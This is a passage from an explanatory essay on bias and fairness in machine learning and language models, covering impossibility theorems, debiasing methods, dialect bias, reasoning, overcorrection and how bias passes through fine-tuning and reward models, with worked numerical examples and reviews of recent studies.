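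The result needs both conditions, although the paper's abstract describes it more broadly, as if removing group information always removed the predictive signal too. Suppose one group of 100 has 50 capable people and another group of 100 has 20. A firm that knew exactly who was capable and chose 30 people from each group would choose 30 capable people from the first, and all 20 capable people plus 10 others from the second. The selection rates would match and the choices would still depend heavily on ability, but the true positive rates would be 60% and 100%.

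Partial fairness leaves more room. For a yes/no decision, Matsui Smola and Smola prove that in each group

TPR − FPR ≤ (S + E) / D

where S is the gap in selection rates, E is the larger of the gaps in true and false positive rates, and D is the gap in base rates. The left-hand side measures how well the model separates capable people from the rest, so the inequality sets the least unfairness that a model of a given usefulness must have.

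In the hiring example, D is 0.10 and TPR − FPR is 0.48 in group A and 0.50 in group B, so S + E must be at least 0.05. The model's total is 0.36, from a gap of 0.20 in selection rates and 0.16 in false positive rates. Unequal base rates account for only a small part of its unfairness, though the features available to the firm may not allow a model that reaches the minimum. When Matsui Smola and Smola tested existing methods for learning fair features on three datasets, most results also fell well short of the best the inequality allows.

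### Three further sources of conflict

In *No-Free-Fairness* (2026), the computer scientist Khoat Than argues that disparity can arise even when definitions of fairness do not conflict. He compares two groups' error rates as a ratio and traces differences to the task, the amount of data and the type of model.

Some predictions are harder to make about one group than another. Suppose that, with the information available, the lowest possible error rate is 5% in group A and 20% in group B, and that the groups are the same size. The most accurate model is wrong 12.5% of the time overall. To equalise the error rates, a developer has to raise group A's to at least 20%, so the overall rate also rises to at least 20%. In general, a model with equal error rates has an overall error rate at least as high as the harder group's minimum. Equal rates are possible here, but they require more mistakes about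 group A and don't help anyone in group B. Better information about group B, such as a more accurate medical test, could lower that group's minimum.

Than's second theorem shows that limited data can cause errors even when every label is correct and a perfect model exists. For any number of examples, n, he divides the people outside one group into at least 2n types and assigns each type a yes or no at random. The examples cover at most half of the types, and the learner can only guess about the rest, so on average it is wrong about people outside the group at least a quarter of the time. This is a larger version of the problem of the eight combinations.

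The theorem describes a worst case in which the labels follow no pattern. Real data usually have patterns, and when they do, more examples help. The theorem also does not prove that error rates must be unequal. Than shows that the ratio between the error rates is at least 1/4 on average, with a minimum value set for the denominator to avoid dividing by a number close to zero. Equal error rates give a ratio of 1, which satisfies this bound.

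He also claims that strict fairness can require exponentially more data. The exponential figure depends on letting the floor shrink very slowly as the data grow. The inequality behind it applies to every learner, including one that ignores fairness, so it does not show that fairness itself requires more data.

The third source is a model that is too simple for one group. Suppose a model predicts illness from a single cutoff on a blood measure, but in group B both very low and very high values are signs of illness. No single cutoff works well for group B, however much data the developer collects. The rule about overall error applies again, except that it now uses the lowest error this type of model can reach for group B instead of the lowest possible error. A model with two cutoffs would solve the problem. Than suggests that such limits may help explain persistent bias in large language models,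 but he does not test the idea.

### How large the conflict is in practice

Most of these theorems are about exact equality, which few organisations need. If the firm in the hiring example required a true positive rate of 80% and a precision of 70% in both groups, the false positive rates would be 34% and 23%. If it accepted gaps of up to five percentage points, this model would qualify:

| Measure | Group A | Group B |
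|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 40% |
| True positive rate | 77.5% | 82.5% |
| Precision | 72.5% | 67.5% |
| False positive rate | 29.4% | 26.5% |

When two groups have similar base rates, letting a model's true positive rate and precision differ slightly between them nearly closes the gap in false positive rates. The same adjustment does less when base rates are further apart. With base rates of 50% and 20%, and with true positive rates and precision around 80%, it leaves a gap of about 10 percentage points in false positive rates.

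Kleinberg and colleagues prove that approximate fairness requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect predictions, but their main statement of the result does not quantify "nearly". Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) looked at realistic margins in *The Possibility of Fairness*, first replacing precision with accuracy, which simplifies the mathematics. For two groups with base rates of 30% and 50%, their formula implies that three-quarters of all possible pairs of false positive and false negative rates are compatible with keeping the groups within five percentage points of each other on both rates and on accuracy. With a two-point margin, the share is 36%. These figures show how loose the constraint is, but they don't measure how easily a developer could build a good model, because many of those pairs belong to poor ones.

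They then tested the harder combination of false positive rates, false negative rates and precision on real data. For each task, a program searched for a set of people of a given size that met all three requirements within a small margin, with a precision of up to 70%. It found at least one workable size for 29 of 32 pairings of a task with a protected attribute. *Embracing Contradiction* (Dai and Xiao, 2025) cites the study as evidence from 18 real datasets, but the study's preprint lists five, with 16 prediction tasks.

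The program selected people using their true outcomes, so Bell and colleagues showed that fair selections exist but not how to train a model to find them. A fair selection may also be the wrong size for the organisation's needs. In a diabetes dataset where 90% of the women and 45% of the men had the condition, the program found fair selections only when it selected between 5% and 10% of the patients. A screening service that selected so few would miss most of the people who were ill.

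Base rates near 50% made success more likely. On a German-language exam in Ukraine, where the rates were 27% for rural pupils and 9% for urban pupils, the program failed at every size. On a US dataset about travel times, it succeeded for a wide range of sizes, even though the gap between racial groups was wider, with rates from 49% to 69%. Checking more groups makes the problem harder, because dividing people by both race and sex produces base rates at least as far apart as dividing them by race alone.

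Choosing how large a gap to accept is a moral decision. If each of two groups has 100,000 capable applicants, a gap of five percentage points in true positive rates means that the model rejects 5,000 more of them in one group than in the other.

Dai and Xiao argue that developers should keep measuring fairness in several conflicting ways, because each measure reflects a moral view that some of the people affected hold. They also point out that some measures reduce accuracy more than others. Demographic parity reduces it when base rates differ, since a theorem they cite shows that the two groups' error rates must add up to at least the gap in base rates. In the example where the firm knew exactly who was capable and chose 30 people from each group, it wrongly rejected 20 people in one group and wrongly accepted 10 in the other, so its error rates of 20% and 10% added up to exactly the 30-point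 gap. By contrast, several studies that Dai and Xiao review equalised error rates with little loss of accuracy.

### Bias that the theorems do not excuse

Some researchers reject the idea that bias is built into the technology. McCalla, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders*, gave ten versions of language models 1,152 invented patient descriptions. These paired the same clinical text with different races, sexes, ages and circumstances. When the symptoms were ambiguous, the models' odds of diagnosing depression were six times as high for Black patients as for White patients.

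McCalla and colleagues name training data and training methods as the most probable causes and call them "modifiable factors rather than inherent limitations". This is a hypothesis, since they did not look inside the models or test a remedy. But the theorems about base rates cannot explain the bias they found, because every group had the same symptoms and the base rates were therefore equal by design. A model that ignored race would have given Black and White patients the same diagnoses without losing accuracy.

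The conflict that Chouldechova and Kleinberg and colleagues describe is different, because it remains even when every record is correct. Breast cancer is more common in women than in men, so a hospital with flawless records and a useful but imperfect model would still have to choose which measures to equalise. Whatever it chooses, the model will be biased by some other standard, and in that sense nobody can remove all bias from it. If the hospital cares only about equal opportunity, it can in principle meet that standard exactly by using a different cutoff for each group, where the law allows it.

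Better records can still remove the conflict if the recorded gap in base rates is a mistake. If the assessors in the example of the school graduates were prejudiced, the two groups' true base rates are equal, and correct labels would remove both the label bias and the conflict. The conflict would remain if the assessors were right, because the base rates would then really differ.

An impossibility theorem is therefore a weak defence for a vendor whose model has a large gap between groups. The vendor would also have to show that the base rates really differ, name the standard the model meets instead, and calculate how much of the gap that difference makes unavoidable.

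## What debiasing methods remove and what they leave

In the hiring example, the difference in base rates made only a small part of the model's unfairness unavoidable. Developers can try to remove the rest by changing the training data, editing the model's internal representations, or training it to give different answers. These methods reduce bias, but developers' own measurements often overstate the reduction.

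### Deleting the protected attribute

The simplest method is to leave the protected attribute out of the data. Suppose a firm's records cover 1,000 applicants from group A, of whom it hired 500, and 1,000 from group B, of whom it hired 200. A model that predicts the firm's decisions from group alone gives each applicant in A a 50% chance of being hired and each applicant in B a 20% chance, a gap of 30 percentage points. The developer then deletes the group but keeps the applicants' addresses. In this city, 80% of group A live in the north and 80% of group B live in the south. The firm never looked at addresses, and within each group it hired northerners and southerners at the same rate.

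| Area | Applicants from A | Hired from A | Applicants from B | Hired from B | Share hired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 800 | 400 | 200 | 40 | 44% |
| South | 200 | 100 | 800 | 160 | 26% |

Addresses had no influence on the firm's decisions, but they help predict those decisions because they partly reveal a person's group. A model trained on addresses gives northerners a 44% chance and southerners 26%. The average chance is then 40.4% for group A and 29.6% for group B, so deleting the group attribute has reduced the gap from 30 points to 10.8. If 95% of each group lived in its own part of the city, the gap would still be 24.3 points. Real records contain many such features, and together they can reveal nearly as much as the deleted attribute, as they did for gender in the Adult dataset.

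Deletion is harder still with text, because people's wording carries information about them. Field (2026), in *It's How You Ask*, tested four language models on three types of workplace document. Some prompts contained hedges, tag questions such as "isn't it?", and collective reference such as "we", all of which are more common in women's writing. The models answered those prompts with shorter, less formal and less sophisticated text. Signing the prompt with a man's or a woman's name made no consistent difference. A company that removed names from its prompts would therefore still have left in the wording that affected the responses.

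Some of this effect may come from the model matching its user's tone, which many users would want. But the effect persisted after Field controlled for prompt complexity and for features that the model carried over into its reply. Users cannot easily protect themselves, since few people notice how often they hedge.

### Adding examples

More data from a missing group helps when the missing data are the problem, as they largely seem to have been for the systems that misjudged dark-skinned women's faces. One way to check is to train a model only on the missing group, as Jingwei Li and colleagues did in a 2022 study in *Science Advances*. Their models predicted people's behavioural traits from scans of brain activity, using one dataset of adults and one of older children. When white Americans dominated the training data, the models generally made larger errors for Black Americans. Training only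 on Black Americans made predictions for them more accurate than training on an equal mix of the two groups, but still less accurate than predictions for white Americans.

If underrepresentation were the only cause, that last step should have closed the gap, so something else must account for what remains. For example, standard brain templates may fit some groups' scans less well, or the behavioural tests may measure the traits less accurately in Black participants. Adding more scans processed and scored in the same way would not fix either problem.

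When labels are biased, adding examples can make a model worse while its test results improve. Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky (2022), in *More Data Can Lead Us Astray*, studied active learning, in which a program chooses examples for people to label next. They tested five ways of choosing examples, three of them designed to make the model fairer, and measured the results against both the biased labels and a second set they treated as correct.

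Their first test used the Adult dataset, in which about a third of men and a tenth of women earn over $50,000. The researchers imagined a developer who uses income as a stand-in for what people's skills deserve. To create the "correct" labels, they switched the labels of randomly chosen women from low to high until women had the same share of high labels as men. The models trained on the original labels, starting with ten people and adding up to 200.

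With a method called fair active learning, the accuracy gap between men and women shrank as the data grew when measured against the recorded labels, but widened when measured against the correct ones. By the recorded labels, predictions were also less accurate for men, which wrongly made them look like the worse-served group. This happened because few women have a high-income label, so a model that predicts "low" for most women counts as accurate for them. A program that selects the worse-served group for improvement would have selected men.

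The second test used 1,471 tweets that crowdworkers had judged for offensive language. For each tweet, the researchers trained on the label from the annotator whose accuracy differed most between African American English and other tweets. They treated as correct an earlier set of labels from annotators who had been told to consider context. Again, the measured gap approached zero while the true gap grew.

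Both tests are harsh. The tweet labels are a deliberate worst case. In the income test, the researchers picked at random which women to switch, so no model could have identified them. This limited how accurate any model could be for women, and part of the widening gap may come from the model getting better at predicting for men. Still, the tests show a real danger in the common advice to collect more diverse data. A developer who follows it without checking the labels can pay for a larger dataset, see the measured gap shrink, and release a more biased model.

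### Reweighting

A developer who cannot collect more data can change how much each example counts. In the firm's records, 700 of the 2,000 applicants got the job, or 35%. If hiring had nothing to do with group, the firm would have hired 350 people from each. Reweighting gives each combination of group and outcome the weight

weight = expected number / actual number

and multiplies the model's error on each example by that weight during training.

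| Group and outcome | Actual number | Expected number | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, hired | 500 | 350 | 0.70 | 350 |
| A, rejected | 500 | 650 | 1.30 | 650 |
| B, hired | 200 | 350 | 1.75 | 350 |
| B, rejected | 800 | 650 | 0.8125 | 650 |

Hired members of B now count 1.75 times each, and the weighted hiring rate is 35% in both groups. This removes the 30-point gap from the data without changing any labels or adding people. The trained model may still show a gap, because the other features still differ between the groups. Reweighting may also barely change a large neural network that fits every training example perfectly, because the example weights multiply the network's errors and it has hardly any left.

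The records also don't show which applicants the firm wrongly rejected. Suppose 200 of the applicants from B went to a university that the firm knows well, and it hired 100 of them. After reweighting, the hired graduates count as 175 people and the rejected ones as about 81, so the model's estimate for a graduate of that university rises from 50% to 68%. But if the firm rejected every graduate of an evening college out of prejudice, the estimate for them stays at zero, as it did for the school graduates under Jiang and Nachum's method.

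Reweighting therefore helps the members of group B who resemble the people the firm already liked. This correction is right only if the firm's errors were random and the two groups really have the same base rate.

### Erasing group information inside a model

A developer can try to remove information about a group from a model's representations instead of changing the data. The best-known early attempt involved word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words, with similar lists for words used in similar ways. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) showed that embeddings trained on news articles contained gender stereotypes.

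The researchers compared pairs such as "she" and "he" to find the direction in which the numbers representing each word change with gender. They then subtracted that direction from every word that should be gender-neutral. If "nurse" has a value of −0.6 on the gender direction and 0.5 on another, its values become 0 and 0.5. A second step adjusts the gendered pairs so that "nurse" is equally close to "he" and "she". Crowdworkers judged 19% of the analogies from the original embeddings to be stereotyped, compared with 6% after debiasing.

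Gonen and Goldberg objected in *Lipstick on a Pig* (2019) that the method hides the bias. Bolukbasi and colleagues' guarantee holds, but it covers only one direction in the embedding space, and the stereotype is also present in which words are close to each other. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver", which were also associated with women before treatment. Gonen and Goldberg took the 500 words most strongly associated with women before treatment and the 500 most strongly associated with men, and used a program to sort them into two clusters by their treated embeddings. The clusters matched the original association for 92.5% of the words. A hiring model built on these embeddings could therefore still learn to treat the words associated with women as a group.

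Later methods give a stronger guarantee. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) takes a model's activations on examples whose group the developer knows and calculates the smallest change that makes the average activations the same in every group. The paper proves that a linear classifier, one that adds up weighted features, then predicts the group no better than a classifier that ignores the activations, provided the developer fits it with any of the usual (convex) measures of error. The developer can apply the change at each layer of a language model in turn.

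LEACE's guarantee covers only linear classifiers. In the earlier example, both groups have an average age of 40, so a linear classifier fitted to age can't separate them. But a classifier that uses the distance from 40 separates them perfectly, because everyone in group A is 40 and everyone in group B is older or younger. The later layers of a language model can also use such nonlinear patterns, so information that LEACE hides from a linear classifier may still affect the model's answers.

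Removing every trace of the group would bring back the problem of scrubbed features. If base rates differ and the features must match in every respect the theorem requires, they lose their predictive value. Partial erasure may also do damage. Field found that the models encode the features of women's writing in early layers, entangled with other features, so subtracting one probably disturbs the others. The developer also needs to know which group each training example belongs to, which is easy when the examples are words like "he" and "she" but often not when they are people.

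### Alignment training

*Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji, 2026), a commentary, questions whether cleaner data could ever be enough. It points out that models often exaggerate the biases in their training data and sometimes add new ones. For instance, language models prefer text written by language models, and in one study they developed biases towards invented groups that no training text could have described. Developers of chatbots therefore rely heavily on alignment training, the part of post-training that rewards answers people find helpful and harmless. This training visibly works on direct questions. When asked whether it prefers one race to another, a typical chatbot objects to the question.

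In *Redirected, Not Removed*, Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave about 45,000 prompts to seven models, most of them small or fast versions such as GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. The prompts covered seven tasks and nine types of bias, including caste, social class and accent. In the decision task, the model is asked to choose one of two groups for a position of authority, and the right response is to refuse. In the sentence completion task, it continues a sentence about a member of a group in a positive or negative tone. The stereotype score is the percentage of non-refusal answers that match the stereotype, and 50% means no leaning either way.

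| Model and task | Prompts refused | Stereotype score |
|---|---|---|
| Average of seven models, decisions | 16.1% | 98.0% |
| Average of seven models, sentence completion | 9.7% | 81.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, decisions | 22.9% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, sentence completion | 1.6% | 57.4% |

Kumar and colleagues conclude that alignment leads models to resist stereotypes when a prompt is obviously a test of bias and to reproduce them when it is not. These figures fit that conclusion poorly. The models refused decision prompts, the more obvious test, more often than sentence completions, but when they answered, their answers were more stereotyped. Even counting refusals as unbiased, roughly 82% of decision prompts got a stereotyped answer, compared with about 74% of sentence completions. The best support for the conclusion comes from another obvious test, which asks which of two scenarios is more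 plausible. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the stereotype in only 16% of its answers on that test.

The results show that a model's measured bias depends heavily on the task. GPT-5.4-mini looks nearly neutral in one row of the table and completely stereotyped in another. The results also show that a model can refuse a quarter of the prompts and stereotype in all the rest, so refusing is different from being unbiased.

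The models also refused negative prompts about caste and race more often than positive ones. Some prompts left a blank for a group, as in "The ___ person was considered pure and sacred". The models refused 8.7% of the caste prompts and 13.6% of the race prompts when the description was negative, compared with 1.0% and 3.4% when it was positive. A model that refuses to call one caste polluted may therefore still call another pure, and whenever the models answered, they almost always picked the group the stereotype suggests. For social class and accent, refusal rates were nearly the same for negative and positive prompts.

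Whether alignment caused these patterns is less certain. Kumar and colleagues, who work for Enkrypt AI, a company that sells AI safety tools, compared finished products from different developers. They treat the two Grok models as less aligned because these rarely refused and stereotyped on every task, but the Grok models also differ from the others in many other ways. The earlier comparisons of open models before and after post-training provide better evidence, and they found that the associations hardly changed. Together, the studies suggest that alignment training does more to change when a model expresses stereotypes than to remove the ones it has learned.

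### Dialect as a hidden cue

If that is right, the stereotype should reappear when a prompt does not mention the group. In the classic demonstration, a 2024 study in *Nature*, Valentin Hofmann and colleagues gave models the same content in African American English and in Standard American English. When asked directly about African Americans, the models described them in positive terms. Marin-Llobet and colleagues recount that when dialect was the only clue to a speaker's race, several widely used models were more likely to give speakers of African American English lower-status jobs, convict them of crimes and sentence them to death.

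Hofmann's models are now old, and the study compared only two dialects. African American English differs from Standard American English in both its typical speakers' race and its prestige, so the models might be reacting to either. Chowdhury Abdullah and Rita Orji of Dalhousie University in Canada added two Nigerian varieties in a study that won a best paper award at an AI ethics conference in October 2026. They wrote 260 sets of sentences, each expressing the same meaning in Standard American English, African American Vernacular English, Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin (Dalhousie News, *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?*, 2026). Speakers of both Nigerian varieties are mostly Black, but the standard variety has more prestige, so a model that reacts mainly to prestige should treat the two differently.

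Abdullah and Orji then asked ten open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download) to judge the writer as a possible tenant, neighbour or roommate. They recorded over half a million probabilities for positive words such as "reliable" and negative ones such as "shady". The models associated different dialects with different stereotypes.

In an interview with both researchers (Smith 2026, *Studying covert dialect bias of large language models*), Abdullah explains that this bias lies in the probabilities the model gives to words, so ordinary tests of the final text miss it. A landlord who never sees a biased sentence could still be affected by it, for example by using software that ranks applicants by such probabilities. Differences in how the model judges people could also come from formality, although the researchers claim they must come from dialect. A sentence can become less formal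 without changing its meaning, and a model may judge someone who writes casually to a landlord differently, whatever their dialect. The effect on that applicant is the same whether the cause is dialect or informality.

Models can be biased against a group even when the prompt names it. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) found that every model it tested linked speakers of dialects such as Bavarian with negative adjectives and made biased decisions about them. The bias was stronger when the prompt called the person a dialect speaker than when the person simply wrote in dialect. For African Americans, the bias is stronger when the person writes in dialect than when the prompt names the group. One explanation is that developers train models carefully on questions about race but rarely consider speakers of German dialects. Kumar and colleagues similarly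 found the strongest stereotypes in the types of bias that researchers have studied least. If that explanation is right, alignment covers the groups that developers thought to include, and a good score for one group is weak evidence about another.

*The Dialect Tax* (2026) traced disadvantages for dialect speakers through each component of a language model and found that every stage adds to them. Individual remedies reduced some measured gaps but did not resolve the underlying one, so the paper recommends evaluating a remedy across the whole process. A developer who fixes a filter that discards dialect text should also check whether the finished model is still biased against people who write in dialect.

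### Reasoning before answering

Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which could either correct a stereotype or give the model more opportunity to justify one. Apsel and Jones (2026) tested the effect on 15 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*. In the gender and career test, the model gets a shuffled list of words about work and family and must put a name, such as "Ben" or "Julia", next to each. If every career word goes to Ben and every family word to Julia, the score is 1. The reverse scores −1, and an even split scores 0. They ran each test 50 times with and without reasoning.

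| Model family | Without reasoning | With reasoning | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 0.413 | 0.130 | −69% |
| Claude | 0.589 | 0.181 | −69% |
| Gemini | 0.519 | 0.491 | −5% (not significant) |
| Llama | 0.462 | 0.461 | 0% (not significant) |

The reduction in bias reached 91% in some settings. Of the two large reductions, Claude's is more convincing than GPT's because the researchers switched reasoning on and off in the same model, Claude Opus 4.1. For GPT, they compared two models, GPT-4.1 and o3, which may differ in more than reasoning. Gemini also has a reasoning switch, but its results barely changed, so reasoning alone cannot be enough. Apsel and Jones also cite earlier studies in which reasoning increased bias on some direct tests.

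A second experiment helps explain the difference. Some words are neutral in meaning but usually appear with positive or negative words, such as "restoring" with peace or health and "causing" with damage or illness. Apsel and Jones found no corresponding reduction in these associations, though reasoning should have weakened them too if it weakened learned associations in general. The effect also varied by topic, from largest for the stereotype that links Black people with guilt to close to zero for skin tone, where words such as "dark" and "light" have many innocent uses.

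Reasoning probably helps by letting a model recognise a stereotype and apply its alignment training, while leaving the association itself in place. If so, developers cannot rely on reasoning to catch stereotypes that the model does not recognise as sensitive, such as those about German dialects.

Lee and Lai (2026, *Nature Machine Intelligence*) looked for bias in models' reasoning rather than their answers. Psychologists measure implicit bias in people by timing how quickly they sort words, since people usually take longer over pairings that go against a stereotype. Lee and Lai adapted this method by counting the tokens that reasoning models produced while sorting. Most of the five models they tested used more tokens when the instructions required counter-stereotypical pairings, which suggests that reasoning models still have stereotypical associations.

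The two studies are compatible, because a model can retain an association and still give a balanced answer. A model might use more tokens because the pairing is harder for it to process, as it would be for a person, or because it detects a stereotype and discusses whether to follow the instruction, which is what its developers want. The token count alone does not show which explanation is right, and the written reasoning may not either, since it does not always include what determined the answer. The extra tokens also do no direct harm to an applicant whom the model treats correctly. Token counts are therefore useful as a sign that an association has survived training, but the answers are better evidence of how a model treats people.

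### Overcorrection

A correction can also go too far. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the stereotype in only 16% of its answers about plausibility, which is further from the neutral 50% than GPT-5.4-mini was in sentence completion, but in the opposite direction. This skew would matter little in a story, but it would make a model's estimates of real frequencies wrong.

*Analyzing and Correcting Benevolence Bias in Large Language Models* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures a broader form of overcorrection. Social scientists increasingly use language models to simulate survey respondents, giving the model a description of a person to play. The researchers put 406 questions from sources such as the World Values Survey to widely used models and compared the answers with those of real people. The models leaned slightly towards the kinder and more socially approved answer. On a scale where the human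 average is 0, the mean shift was 0.027 overall, 0.059 for answers that make a person look good and 0.066 for avoiding harm. All 18 models in the main analysis shifted towards answers that make a person look good.

Li and colleagues compared Qwen2.5 models before and after instruction tuning, a part of post-training, to find the source of the bias. The lean towards benevolence grew at four of the five sizes tested and fell slightly at the fifth. So most of this bias seems to come from the same kind of training that developers use to suppress stereotypes. Turning on reasoning reduced the bias in all three models tested but did not remove it.

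The average shift is small, but the models also lost part of the range found among real people. Li and colleagues rewrote the descriptions to make the people the models played selfish, antisocial and tolerant of harm. The three models tested became less kind on some questions, but on helping others, avoiding harm and looking good they never fell below the average real respondent. A simulation of public opinion that used these models would include hardly any of the harsher people who vote.

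This may be what developers intended for a chatbot that gives advice, but it becomes training-induced bias when the model has to represent a population that includes unkind people. A bank's prejudiced records are likewise suitable for one purpose and not another.

Li and colleagues propose a correction that needs no retraining. They ask the model each question twice, once as the described person and once as a neutral respondent with no description. They then calculate

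corrected probability ∝ P(answer | person) / P(answer | neutral)^α

where ∝ means that the results are rescaled to add up to 1, and α sets the strength of the correction. Suppose a model that plays a harsh person gives the kind answer a probability of 60%, and as a neutral respondent gives it 80%. With α at 0.5, the corrected probability is about 43%, and with α at 1 it is 27%.

In the Qwen3-32B model, a correction strength of about 0.5 brought all six categories of answer close to the human average, while a strength of 1 pushed several below it. The neutral answer contains both the model's bias toward overly kind answers and accurate information about what most people say, so dividing by it removes some of each. Finding the right strength requires answers from real people, but researchers often simulate answers to avoid the cost of collecting real ones.

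## How leftover bias passes into later systems

Developers rarely build an AI system from scratch. They adapt existing models, use models to grade other models' answers, and train on text that models wrote and records of decisions that models helped make. Bias left in one system can therefore pass to the next, whose developers may never have seen the data the bias came from.

### Fine-tuning a biased model

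Suppose a hiring model has learned from many firms' records to take two points off the score of anyone who went to a women's college. A small firm then fine-tunes the model on records of its own 500 employees, none of whom went to a women's college. Even if the firm's records are fair, the model can still apply the penalty.

In a model that simply adds up weighted features, it survives intact. After each example, training changes a feature's weight in proportion to

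(prediction − label) × value of the feature

The value of "went to a women's college" is 0 for all 500 employees, so every change to its weight is 0 and the weight stays at −2. Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022) start from this argument in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* and test it on image-recognition networks, which have many layers. They added a small yellow square to some of the dog photographs in ImageNet, so that a model trained on the collection learned to associate the square with dogs. They then fine-tuned the model on other pictures and counted how often adding a square made it misclassify a picture it had previously got right. They retrained only the last layer in some runs and every layer in others.

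| Layers retrained | No squares in the new pictures | Squares spread at random over the new pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer only | Square still misleads the model | Bias not fully removed |
| All layers | Square misleads the model less often | Bias removed |

Bias learned from natural cues also carried over to retrained models. One model learned to tell dogs from cats using photographs in which people appeared only with the dogs. The researchers then retrained all its layers on photographs without people, but the presence of a person still swayed its answers.

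Wang and Russakovsky (2023) reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*. They took a model trained to recognise gender and fine-tuned it to detect 11 features in photographs of celebrities, using 1,024 photographs each time and retraining every layer. For seven features, the resulting model was no more biased than those fine-tuned from less gendered models. Bias carried over for the other four: earrings, brown hair, blond hair and bags under the eyes. The starting model stopped mattering with enough photographs, about 512 for earrings and 4,096 for eye bags.

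They also found that changing the mix of photographs could remove much of the bias. In one test, women made up only 20% of the people with eye bags, and MoCo, a widely used pre-trained model, learned to label men as having eye bags when they had none. The table shows the effect of raising that share in the training photographs while leaving the test photographs unchanged. AUC measures how well the model separates faces with eye bags from faces without them, on the same scale as sAUC.

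| Women's share of training faces with eye bags | Gap in false positive rates | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 46 points | 0.88 |
| 30% | 27 points | 0.88 |
| 40% | 5 points | 0.85 |

A developer who cannot collect new photographs can reweight the old ones. Reweighting to 40% cut the gap from 45 points to 17.

Wang and Russakovsky think the two studies probably disagree because Salman and colleagues froze layers. That can only be part of the reason, because Salman and colleagues also saw bias survive when they retrained every layer. The bias survived when the new pictures did not contain the cue. Wang and Russakovsky's photographs always included both men and women, so retraining on them could correct what the model had learned about gender. The studies also measured different things. Salman and colleagues added a cue and checked whether the answer changed, while Wang and Russakovsky compared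 error rates on ordinary photographs, which can miss a bias that appears only with an unusual cue.

Research on text fits the same explanation. In *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*, Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024) fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to identify people's occupations from their biographies and to detect toxic comments. Adding random noise to BERT's word embeddings before fine-tuning hardly changed the bias of the finished classifiers. The share of women in the fine-tuning biographies for each occupation explained more of the bias than BERT's own associations did. Steed and colleagues found much the same on these tasks in 2022.

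But the title of the 2024 paper overstates its results. When the researchers deleted every comment that mentioned terms such as "gay" from the fine-tuning data, bias fell only in models with no pre-training. Pre-trained BERT still classed the single word "gay" as toxic, probably because of how people used the word in its pre-training text. Like hiring nobody from a women's college, deleting the comments left no examples that could correct the model. Jigsaw's remedy provides such examples by adding harmless comments that contain these words.

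Correcting bias in the pre-trained model also reduces bias after fine-tuning, though less than correcting it during fine-tuning. In *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020) trained a hate-speech detector to rely less on the names of groups, then fine-tuned it on new examples without further correction. They measured bias by adding up how far the false positive rate for each group's name departed from the overall rate. The total was 17.7 without the early correction, 10.0 with it, and 4.8 when they corrected the bias during the final fine-tuning.

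A developer can therefore overwrite much of an inherited bias, but has to know which bias to look for. Salman and colleagues fine-tuned a standard ImageNet model on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of animals and vehicles. ImageNet has a class for tennis balls, and when the researchers laid a yellow circle over a picture, the fine-tuned model changed its answers, while a model trained only on CIFAR-10 did not. Few developers would think to test a classifier of animals and vehicles for this bias.

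### Reward models

During post-training, a chatbot produces far more answers than people could rate, so developers train a reward model to rate them. They take an existing language model and replace the output that predicts the next token with one that produces a single number, the score. They then train it on pairs of answers for which a person has marked the better one. The standard method assumes that

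P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

so a lead of two points means that 88% of people would prefer A. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as well as possible.

The developers then train the chatbot to give high-scoring answers without moving too far from its original behaviour. The ideal result is

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(β × score)

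where β sets how much the scores count. Suppose a chatbot is equally likely to answer "love" and "freedom", and the reward model scores "love" one point higher. With β at 1, the chatbot becomes 2.7 times as likely to say "love". A bias from pre-training can enter this formula twice, through the chatbot's old probabilities and through the scores.

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested whether bias passes into later systems through reward models' scores. They examined ten leading reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and some on Google's Gemma. They gave each model 54 versions of questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had it score every possible one-word answer. They then compared the scores for words about achieving one's own goals, such as "success", with the scores for words about relationships,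 such as "family". Psychologists call these values agency and communion.

The models built on Llama ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than the models built on Gemma did. The ten best-scoring answers included, on average, five communion words and no agency words in the Gemma group, compared with 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words in the Llama group. The pre-trained versions of Llama and Gemma already differed in the same direction in the probabilities they assigned to these words.

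Since the ten models also differed in their preference data, the researchers trained their own pairs of reward models, one built on Llama and one on Gemma, with the same data and settings. With 77,000 preferences, the difference between the two models shrank during the first third of training and then stayed roughly constant. On a second dataset, the two became close after about 100,000 preferences, but a model built on Qwen still differed from both. Another team's Llama and Gemma reward models differed strikingly after more than 630,000 preferences, but that team used a method designed to preserve features of the original model.

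Two reward models that disagree after learning from identical preferences cannot both represent those preferences exactly, so at least one has a residual bias in the statistical sense, though favouring "freedom" over "love" is not unfair to any group. The experiment does not show which model is biased, because it includes no human ranking of the same words. Christian and colleagues did not use their reward models to train a chatbot, so it is unknown how much the difference would affect a chatbot's answers. The study does show that a developer who collects careful, representative ratings can still get a reward model whose values come partly from another source.

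### Training on text that models wrote

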